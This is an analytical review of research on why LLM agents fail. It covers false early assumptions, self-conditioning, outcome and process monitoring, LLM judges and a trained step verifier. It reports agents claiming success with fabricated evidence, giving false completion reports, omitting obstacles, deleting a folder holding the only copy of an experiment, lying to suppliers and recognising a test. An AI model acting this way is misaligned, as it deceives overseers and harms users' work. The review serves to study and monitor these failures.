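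The method works only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves, because a chance of success that starts at zero cannot fall. For the first model, only 21 of 150 tasks qualified. The estimates are also noisy. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it identified the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. Continuations from late steps also have fewer steps left, which lowers their chance of success regardless of what the agent believes.

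| Study | Failed runs | Step marked | Typical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, terminal | 1,184 | Decisive error | Median step 7; median run 27 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues, terminal | 541 | First mistake | Median step 7; median run 24 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues, SWE-bench | 306 | First mistake | Median step 14; median run 23 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues, BixBench | 38 | First mistake | Median step 2.5; median run 9.5 steps |
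| Wang, Wen and colleagues, Who&When | 88 | Origin | Median 0.18 of the run |
| Shen and colleagues, SWE-bench | 47 | Largest drop in the chance of success | Median 0.28 of the run |
| Liang and colleagues, web search | 1,243 | Step that established the failure | 45.9% in the final third |

Two rows of the table cover SWE-bench tasks but show different results. The models and the selection of tasks differ, but the definitions probably explain part of the gap. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if the agent commits to something, so opening a file can't be one. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of decisive steps were reads. An agent may open the wrong file, form a wrong theory, and state or act on it several steps later. The chance of success would fall when the agent formed the theory, but an annotator using Rahman and colleagues' definition would mark the later step.

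Another weakness of giving an error's position as a fraction of the run is that the fraction depends on how long the run continues afterward, so the same error looks earlier if the agent keeps trying for longer. An error at step 7 is 70% of the way through a 10-step run but 7% of the way through a 100-step run.

### Failures with no single turning point

Some failures have no step that an annotator can point to. The counts that Rahman and colleagues give for TRAVERSE imply the following division:

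| | First mistake marked | No first mistake marked |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | 808 |
| Task failed | 779 | 588 |

The 588 runs in the bottom right make up 43% of all failures. The share was 50% in software engineering, 43% in terminal work and 28% in science. Rahman and colleagues describe these runs as failures that build up over several weak decisions.

They judge each step on the evidence available at the time, so an agent can fail without making a mistake, for example by reasonably trusting out-of-date documentation. This could explain some of the 588 runs, and annotators may have overlooked a mistake in others. Zhao and colleagues assign every failed run a decisive error, so a reader has to pick a step even if none was a mistake.

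The measurements by Shen and colleagues suggest that gradual failure is common. They call a failure a *cliff* if one step accounts for at least half of the total loss in the chance of success, and *erosion* otherwise. If the chance falls from 0.6 to 0.5, then to 0.1 and then to 0, the failure is a cliff, because the largest drop is 0.4 of the 0.6 lost. Four equal drops from 0.6 to 0 would be erosion, since each is only a quarter of the loss. Erosion accounted for 30 of the 47 failures by their main model and 40 of the 60 by the weaker one.

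A gradual decline doesn't rule out a false early assumption. An agent might adopt one at step 3 and still have a fair chance of noticing it, then lose a little of that chance with every step that builds on it. The curve would slope gently even though the failure had a single origin. A gradual decline is therefore a problem mainly for methods that must identify a single step, and less so for the idea that early beliefs matter.

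### Longer tasks

False assumptions may account for a smaller share of failures as tasks get longer, because other failures grow faster. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026) with a benchmark called HORIZON. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't make a task longer. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs in web browsing, operating systems, databases and robot simulation.

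Success fell steeply as tasks got longer. In the robot simulation, GPT-5-mini succeeded 92.6% of the time at the shortest setting and 7.4% at the longest. Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting an instruction given at the start, became the dominant failures in longer tasks. They classify false assumptions as a failure that occurs in both short and long tasks. One of their examples is a database agent that assumes every table has a column called created_at and keeps writing queries that use it.

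In HORIZON's chart of failure types, false assumptions, memory limits and forgotten instructions together make up 27.5% of failures, which is less than Zhao and colleagues attribute to false premises alone. But the categories overlap, and many false early assumptions are probably counted in a separate category for early mistakes that later steps build on. The chart also breaks failures down by type of work instead of task length, so it doesn't show how quickly the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer.

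A language model assigned the failure types, after a check on 40 failed runs. Two human experts had a kappa of 0.61 with each other, and the model had a kappa of 0.84 with one human. The model may have learned that person's habits, so the higher kappa is weak evidence that the labels are right.

### Older models and newer counts

Most of these figures come from models well behind those of late 2026. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B. The coding and terminal runs in TRAVERSE come from five of the same models, and HORIZON used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Only the small science portion of TRAVERSE includes later models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

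Researchers have begun to label runs by newer agents. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) labels decisive errors in 86 failed runs on SWE-bench Pro by models that include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The runs average 119.7 steps, about four times as long as the SWE-bench runs in TRAVERSE. As in the older studies, language models suggested labels and people made the final decisions.

Liang and colleagues collected search runs from eight models with public weights, including GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The most common cause of failure, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers, for instance by settling too soon on one that fitted only some of the clues. In another 22.8%, the agent never looked where the evidence was. Agents that searched more had fewer failures of this second kind but more often mishandled what they found. These categories don't correspond exactly to false premises,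 so we can't use them to update the 30.7% figure.

Even if that share has stayed the same, fewer runs are probably affected now because newer agents fail less often. In the results Rahman and colleagues used for comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81.8% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If false premises still caused 30.7% of the remaining failures, they would cause about one run in 18 to fail, compared with one in five in the older data. This estimate is rough because the two sets of tasks differ and stronger agents may fail for different reasons.

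## Why agents keep building on a false assumption

Rahman and colleagues found that 69.5% of runs with a marked first mistake went on to fail. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged in its later writing that anything had gone wrong. Agents that did notice had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

### Beliefs written into the record

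The model's input at each step includes what it wrote earlier. A guess from step 2 is therefore part of the input at step 3, which may not show which claims the agent checked and which it only assumed. Many agents also keep plans or fact sheets that they consult later. In 74 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, agents kept and reused something faulty, most often by forming a wrong belief, passing it to another agent and then acting on it.

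Errors in the record can also make new errors more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple task. Models received a list of common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Every turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

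If a model had the same accuracy *p* on every turn and never corrected itself, its chance of getting through *H* turns without an error would be *p*ᴴ. Setting this to one half gives

H = ln 0.5 / ln p,

or about 69 turns for a model that is right 99% of the time. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, fell below an even chance within 15 turns, and models became less accurate on individual turns as the task went on.

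Sinha and colleagues tested whether the longer input caused that decline by replacing the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The task and the history length stayed the same, so the errors must have caused the drop.

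Prompting ordinary models to reason before answering didn't remove self-conditioning. It disappeared only in Qwen3 models trained to think before answering, which were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. The record contained their earlier answers but not their earlier reasoning, so they may have worked through each turn afresh. Their training rewarded success on tasks, which may also have made them less likely to continue whatever pattern they saw. Models trained to reason are now standard in agents, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than in 2025.

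A reasoning model can still carry an old error forward. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated the total correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong. If the true total is 40 and the record says 50, a model that adds 7 and reports 57 gets the turn right. A model that resists self-conditioning makes no extra slips because of earlier ones, but it may never find the first one. Similarly, an agent that starts from a false assumption can take sound steps from there and still reach a wrong result.

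When told to recheck the total each turn, Gemma 3 models did better at first but ran out of context sooner, while the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but the task suits that approach because the latest total is all a model needs. A coding agent that could no longer see its first steps would also lose what it had correctly learned from them.

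Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in labelled failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled it. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, which can happen for other reasons, so these estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

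### Contradicting evidence that agents don't use

In the website run, nothing contradicted the agent's assumption until step 23. That was unusual compared with the runs Wang, Wen and colleagues studied. In 68 of their 95 failed runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the agents produced their failing output. In 32 of those 68, the contradicting evidence was already in the log when the error first appeared.

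In 41 of the 68 runs with contradicting evidence, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on as before. For example, one agent assigned to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Together, these two groups make up 88% of the 68 runs. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs, all of which still failed.

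If an agent never mentioned the evidence, it may have overlooked it, and pointing it out might be enough to help. A reminder may achieve little if the agent has already acknowledged the evidence. In 14 further runs, an agent expressed doubt without identifying an error, for instance by asking for verification, and nobody followed up.

The 88% figure probably overstates how often agents ignore evidence in general. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any run that an agent saved by using such evidence. Claude labelled the runs knowing they had failed, and a detail that looks like a clear contradiction in hindsight may have been one of many unexplained details at the time. More than half of the 29 Magentic-One runs in the sample ended in the content-filter crash, which may have prevented some late corrections.

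Zhao and colleagues found error signals in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in. (These must be percentages of the runs that had a signal, since 92% is more than 74%.) They conclude that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it.

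Timing may explain part of this gap. A successful run never locks in, so its agent can respond at any step. The median failed run locked in at about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure, when one appeared, typically came at about step 16. Many agents in failed runs may therefore have had no visible sign to respond to while they could still recover.

### Repairing the wrong cause

An agent may notice that something is wrong without going back to its false assumption. Zhao and colleagues recorded what agents mostly did after lock-in and counted all the remaining steps as wasted.

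| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Some agents detected a failure but repaired the wrong problem. Each repair was plausible given the cause they had assumed. These agents wasted the most steps because they kept working on that cause without reconsidering it.

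An agent with a false assumption is likely to make this kind of misdiagnosis because it treats the assumption as settled and looks for the fault elsewhere. In the sudo run, the agent tried three locations for its directory without checking whether it really lacked permission. Wang, Wen and colleagues saw something similar in teams of agents, which often changed their next action when they replanned but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

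Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed ones took 12. An agent stops repairing once a repair works but may otherwise continue until it gives up or runs out of steps, so this difference doesn't mean that long repairs cause failure.

### Feedback from the environment

Agents that overlook their own mistakes can still recover if the environment exposes them. Rahman and colleagues compared software engineering runs with terminal tasks from Terminal-Bench, which they call computer use. In software engineering, agents reasoned without noticing the first mistake in 76% of cases, but they still solved the task 72% of the time. In terminal work, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time.

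Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software project usually comes with tests that the agent can run as it works. They reveal errors the agent didn't suspect and confirm its repairs. In terminal tasks, an agent may notice that something is wrong but have no reliable way to tell whether its repair worked. A test that looked for the pages inside the repository could have helped the agent in the website run, but the benchmark's tests ran only after the agent had stopped. Agents doing biological data analysis on BixBench tended to miss their mistakes and also failed to fix them.

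The same pattern appeared under all four scaffolds Rahman and colleagues examined, which suggests the scaffold isn't the main cause. But the comparison is between different benchmarks, and the terminal tasks may have been harder for these models. Giving agents the same tasks with and without tests they could run would show how much the feedback contributes.

### Failed runs with mostly correct steps

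A doomed run can consist mostly of steps that annotators labelled correct. We can see how from the error rates Rahman and colleagues measured if we model a run as a chain of correct and wrong steps, where the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was correct. Let *a* be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and *b* the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one.

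In software runs, *b* is 40.4%, so each wrong step has a 59.6% chance of being the last in its streak. The average streak therefore lasts 1/0.596, or about 1.7 steps.

To find the overall share of wrong steps, *w*, note that over a long run the chain must move from correct to wrong as often as it moves back. This means that

(1 − w) × a = w × (1 − b), which gives w = a / (a + 1 − b).

| | Formula | Software | Terminal |
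|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step | *a* | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step | *b* | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average streak of wrong steps | 1 / (1 − *b*) | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Average streak of correct steps | 1 / *a* | 33 steps | 19 steps |
| Long-run share of wrong steps | *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*) | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The streaks of mistakes are short because Rahman and colleagues judge each step separately. If annotators had marked every step that depended on an earlier mistake, a streak in a failed run would usually last until the end. In the website run, an annotator might mark setting up the site in the wrong folder as a mistake but accept many of the later steps that filled in its pages. A return to steps marked correct therefore doesn't mean the agent has recovered.

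Rahman and colleagues also found that the last step was labelled correct in 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, and they call these failures silent. But in the chain, any step late in a run has about a 95% chance of being correct in software work and 89% in terminal work, whether or not the run succeeds. We should therefore expect a correct last step in almost any run, so it is poor evidence of success.

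Wrong steps were 13.7 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one in software runs, and 10.9 times as likely in terminal runs. Differences in task difficulty alone could produce much of this effect. Suppose that each step has a 2% chance of being wrong in 95 of 100 equally long runs and a 50% chance in the other five, and that steps within a run are independent. Most wrong steps then come from the five hard runs, where the next step is also more likely to be wrong. Over all 100 runs, 29.3% of the steps that follow a wrong step are wrong, compared with 3.3% of those that follow a correct one, a ratio of about nine.

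This mix is extreme, and there is other evidence that errors cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues changed only the number of errors in the history, so difficulty can't explain their result, although the effect disappeared in models trained to reason. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, the share of mistakes that were new, rather than results of earlier mistakes, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. A language model classified the mistakes from the logs, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

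### Mistaken beliefs about deliveries

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a much longer job, running a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered goods by email and told a sub-agent to stock the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Runs usually went off course because the agent wrongly believed that an order had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed on that morning that the goods were there, although they could come later in the day. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported that the goods were missing. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later, but it typically looked for another explanation.

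In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent searched for a support team that didn't exist and then declared the business closed. The daily fee continued, which was good evidence that the business was still open. The agent noticed the charges but made them fit its false belief by interpreting them as theft, which it tried to report to the FBI.

Another Sonnet agent hadn't understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed the poor sales on the location and began researching permits for a new one. An agent using Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed increasingly extreme legal threats every day.

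A few agents did recover. One using Gemini 2.0 Flash announced at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread a delivery email and noticed that the email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales.

Running out of memory doesn't explain these failures. Each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (pieces of text) of its history. The Sonnet agents stopped selling an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. Across nine models, the correlation between the day an agent reached the limit and the day its sales stopped was only 0.17.

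Newer agents run the business far better. *Vending-Bench 2*, a later version from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, simulates a full year in which suppliers may deliver late, cheat or go out of business. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, and the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the original benchmark every model on average stopped making sales before the end. Some of the improvement may come from the new version's better tools for notes and reminders. Agents still have a lot of room to improve, since Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

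False beliefs still occur in these runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which mainly covers agents that deliberately lie to suppliers, reports that models "misremember prices all the time". 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a later test, describes a more unusual case. Claude Fable 5.2 realized that it was being tested and took a supplier's closure for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It was partly right, since the benchmark does include such difficulties. But it also placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and it ranked 12th.

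An agent's final balance doesn't show how often it was wrong about a delivery. But the best models stay steadily active throughout the year, which suggests that such mistakes now rarely end their runs.

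## What outcome checks miss, and how well judges find the wrong step

Agents rarely find their own false assumptions, so an outside check is needed, either of a run's result or of its steps.

*Outcome monitoring* gives a whole run τ one verdict, based on how it ended:

g(τ) ∈ {pass, fail}.

*Process monitoring* gives each of the run's *T* steps its own label:

f(τ) = (y₁, y₂, …, y_T), with each y_t ∈ {correct, incorrect}.

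The first mistake is the earliest step *t* for which y_t is "incorrect". Terminal-Bench's tests are a form of outcome monitoring, and the website run fails them. A good process monitor would also identify step 2 as the first mistake.

Step labels began in mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) credits PRM800K, a 2023 dataset that labels about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematical problems. Step labels help find errors that a check of the final answer would miss because they cancel out, and they help locate the faulty line when the answer is wrong. Errors are often harder to undo in an agent's run than in a calculation, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

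### What the end of a run hides

People who check a finished run are likely to start with the last step, which Rahman and colleagues labelled correct in 84.1% of failed runs, much as it would be in any run. In failed terminal runs, the figure was 87.6%, close to the 89% expected of any late step, so the last step tells a checker almost nothing about whether the run failed. But in failed software runs it was only 70.7%, against an expected 95%, so a wrong last step there is a weak sign of failure.

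The agent's closing report can be misleading. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success and supported the claim with fabricated evidence. The fabrication began at or after lock-in in 84% of these runs, and the median start was the lock-in step. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate because a run is already lost. This timing may partly follow from the definitions, since an agent that has begun to fake a result has usually stopped trying to get a real one, and annotators would naturally mark that point as lock-in. Either way, a monitor that looked for fabricated results would catch most of these runs only once they had locked in.

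An agent may also report success because it never learned that its work had failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term *false success* for any claim of completion that the environment's state contradicts. The study covers 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and change records in a database. In one example, an agent told a passenger that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of this.

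Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message:

| Type of task | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The sorting used lists of phrases, such as "successfully" and "I cannot". Advani checked 200 runs by hand, and the human labels matched the sorting in 91.5% of them.

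Most runs succeeded, so the 616 false successes made up only 6% of all runs. As a share of failures, they ranged from 13% to 79% across the eight model families. The highest share was for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the task was complete instead of checks.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could independently check whether the agent's work had succeeded. Advani suggests that this explains the low rate there, but adds that establishing the cause would require more environments of this kind.

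Making the agent check its own result may also help. The agents in *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) designed mechanical parts with computer-aided design software. When they could declare a part finished without seeing its measurements, 22 of the 120 valid parts they declared finished (18.3%) were wrong. In two set-ups that required measurements first, the figures were 5 of 126 (4.0%) and 4 of 89 (4.5%). Many of the wrong parts shared one disputed dimension of an L-shaped bracket, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

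An agent's report can mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", but an agent might also omit an obstacle without intending to deceive, because it thought it had found a way around it. An agent that can't find a file may guess what was in it, and a reader who doesn't know the file was missing has no reason to question the guess.

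An agent's confident message doesn't affect tests of the final state, and every false success in the table failed them. But they cover only what someone thought to check, so they can miss harm done during a run.

Rahman and colleagues searched their runs for unsafe actions and found 65. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, apparently on the false assumption that nobody needed it. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent's work still passed the tests, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

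None of the 65 actions was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. The agent acknowledged a risk in only 3% of cases. But such harm was rare in solved runs. Two language models reviewed the candidates from about 1,150 solved runs, and their counts of runs with an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14.

Step labels can miss this kind of harm too. Annotators marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct, presumably because they were judging progress on the task, and deleting a folder is progress when the task is to free up space.

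*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts 170 confirmed security failures in agents' work into omitted protections, inadequate protections and newly introduced weaknesses. Advani also cites a study by Cao and colleagues, which found that 27% to 78% of reported successes on τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, broke a procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check.

### The case for outcome checks

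Despite these gaps, tests of the final state are hard to replace. They are objective and take few resources to run. Their results also don't depend on the route an agent takes, whereas a process monitor may flag an unusual but valid method as an error.

Solved runs can also contain real mistakes. Rahman and colleagues marked a first mistake in 30% of all solved runs and in 44% of solved software runs. A monitor that rejected every run with a wrong step would discard many solved runs, even if it labeled every step correctly.

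Step labels also take a lot of expert work and are less certain than test results. Fan and colleagues had two experts label each of 8,509 steps, using official solutions and three language models' labels for reference. The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps. Because the models' labels may have influenced them, a separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps.

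But an outcome check needs a test that someone has written, and much everyday work has none. In those cases, people often ask a language model to judge the run instead.

Advani tried this on the customer-service runs with five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. Judges tended to trust confident language. They scored runs containing phrases that asserted completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of task completion, whatever the actual outcome.

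A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than the judges, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It had the advantage of training on labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges had only instructions. In a separate test, hiding the 30 most important phrases that Advani had used to define false success hardly changed the classifier's score, which suggests it hadn't simply learned those phrases.

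### Locating the first mistake

Judges may do better if they have to examine the steps. Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges on 1,423 runs from TRAVERSE. Each judge received the task, the complete run with numbered steps, and a definition of an error. It had to return the number of the first mistaken step, or −1 if it found none. The prompt left out whether the run had passed, but the judge could read to the end, which a live monitor can't do.

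The table shows how often each judge located the first mistake, as a percentage of the runs that contained one.

| Judge | Software, exact step | Software, within 3 steps | Terminal, exact step | Terminal, within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 32.4 | 22.7 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 46.8 |
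| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 41.9 |

No judge found the exact step in even a third of the software or terminal runs. Judges came within three steps much more often, but that margin covers seven steps, about 30% of a typical faulty run of 23 or 24 steps, so a blind guess would also fall inside it fairly often. An approximate answer can still help someone debugging a run, since reading seven steps takes less time than reading all of them.

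On BixBench, the biological data analysis benchmark, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63.2% of the time. These runs were much shorter, and only 38 of them contained a mistake. The annotators also saw suggestions from language models while labeling. They had instructions to check every step themselves, but the suggestions may have moved their labels closer to what a model would choose.

A judge can score badly because it doesn't notice any mistake or because it chooses the wrong step. On software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 more often failed to notice a mistake. The published rates imply that it flagged 97 of the 306 faulty runs and named the right step in 22 of those (23%), while GPT-5.5 flagged 251 and named the right step in 67 (27%). The two models were about equally good at finding the step in the runs they flagged. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better, at 38%.

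### Opposite biases

Rahman and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as a judge that flags too many runs and Claude Opus 4.6 as one that flags too few. In the software runs, GPT-5.5 had 82.0% recall and 60.9% precision, so about two in five of its flags were false alarms. Opus 4.6 had slightly higher precision (66.0%) but only 31.7% recall.

Precision depends on the mix of faulty and clean runs, so it is clearer to compare how often each judge flagged each kind. The figures for clean runs below are calculated from the published precision and the number of runs of each kind.

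| | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, terminal | 98% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal | 92% | about 51% |

Opus 4.6 missed two thirds of the faulty software runs but only 8% of the faulty terminal runs, so how readily it flags faults depends on the kind of work. It also distinguished faulty from clean terminal runs much better than GPT-5.5 did. Anyone correcting for a judge's bias would have to measure it separately for each kind of work.

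The combined scores make the judges look better than they are. Rahman and colleagues report F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

GPT-5.5 had the best F1 on software runs, at 69.9%, and Opus 4.6 had the best on terminal runs, at 88.2%. A judge that flagged every run as faulty without reading it would score 67.5% on software runs and 85.7% on terminal runs. Its recall would be perfect, and its precision would equal the share of faulty runs, which is 51% for software (306 of 600) and 75% for terminal work (541 of 721). On software runs, only GPT-5.5 did better than flagging every run.

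Long runs make false alarms more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to just 2% of correct steps, independently of one another. The chance that it flags a clean run of 36 steps, about the average length of the clean software runs, is

1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.52.

A judge can therefore be right about nearly every step and still flag half of all clean runs.

### Step labels that carry errors forward

A similar problem with length appears in AgentProcessBench, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues. It contains 1,000 runs in which agents searched for information, used software tools or served customers. Each step gets one of three labels: +1 if it is correct and helps the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little. The 0 label is for exploration, such as opening a sensible web address that turns out not to exist.

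Fan and colleagues also give −1 to every later step that depends on a wrong step, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the website run, the pages written in the wrong folder would probably all get −1, whereas Rahman and colleagues' rule might accept many of them.

The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking mode on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and identified the first error in 65.8% of runs. The 65.8% isn't comparable with the TRAVERSE results, because a judge also gets credit for finding no error in a clean run. The runs are also shorter, averaging between 3 and 16 steps depending on the source and whether the agent succeeded.

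On the longest quarter of runs in each source, accuracy on the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points, depending on the judge. Accuracy on individual steps fell less, by 3.8 to 13.5 points. Because these comparisons use runs from the same source, they are less affected by differences between kinds of work than the comparison between TRAVERSE's software runs and its short BixBench runs. However, the longest runs may also come from the hardest tasks.

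The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail leaned toward calling steps correct, often including neutral and wrong ones. GPT-5.5's many false alarms in TRAVERSE can be consistent with this pattern. One false alarm there is enough to flag a whole run, so a judge can be lenient about most steps and still flag many clean runs.

### How Scout learned to label steps

Rahman and colleagues then tested whether a trained verifier could do better than these judges. They built Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier, from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with public weights. Scout reads a finished run, discusses each step and labels it correct or incorrect.

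The training runs had human labels but no explanations. Rahman and colleagues gave each run and its labels to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote an analysis of every step. They had it rewrite any analysis whose conclusions didn't match the labels. They first trained Scout to imitate these analyses, using 1,904 software and terminal runs.

In the second stage, Scout wrote four analyses of the same run, and each received a reward based on how well its labels matched the human ones. Training then made analyses like the better-scoring ones more likely and those like the others less likely.

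The choice of reward matters because most steps are correct, including 91% of those in the full training collection. Rahman and colleagues multiply two recalls: R_c, the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i, the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Averaging them would give half marks to an analysis that labels every step correct and finds no mistakes. Requiring every label to match would give almost every analysis of a long run a score of zero, leaving Scout with nothing to learn from.

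For example, take a run of 30 steps, of which 6 are wrong:

| Labels given | R_c | R_i | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every step incorrect | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 wrong steps caught, 2 false alarms | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5 wrong steps caught, 4 false alarms | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The product is high only if Scout catches real mistakes and leaves correct steps alone.

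It has a weakness early in training, when Scout may write four analyses that all miss every wrong step. All four products are then zero, and Scout can't learn which analysis was better. The full reward therefore includes a second term:

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × V.

For a run that contains mistakes, R_step is the product R_c × R_i. For a clean run, it is 1 if Scout labels every step correct and 0 otherwise. *V* is 1 if Scout correctly classifies the run as clean or faulty, and 0 otherwise. If Scout classifies a faulty run as faulty but flags only correct steps, it scores 0.3. The analysis in the third row of the table scores 0.7 × 0.46 + 0.3, or about 0.62.

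This reward counts all wrong steps equally, so Scout gets no extra credit for finding the first one. If Scout caught five later consequences of a false assumption but missed the step where the agent adopted it, R_i would still be 5/6.

### Choosing among finished runs

Rahman and colleagues write that Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger judges, but the scores in their text are for using Scout to choose among an agent's several attempts at a task. Scout estimates the probability that each attempt is correct, and the user keeps the attempt with the highest estimate. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

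| Benchmark | One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | Chosen by Gemini 3.0 Flash | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 90.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 78.0 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large, but with 89 tasks it amounts to only seven or eight more solved. Scout was trained mostly on terminal runs, and if its training included some of the same tasks, familiarity may have helped. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the best single agent in the comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 76.8% with a single attempt, and choosing with Scout beat that by only 1.2 points. On BixBench, which was absent from the training data, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2% with 16 attempts per task.

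Scout was trained on step labels, but it gave each run one score, so the selection was a form of outcome monitoring. These results therefore don't show that Scout found the step where a run went wrong.

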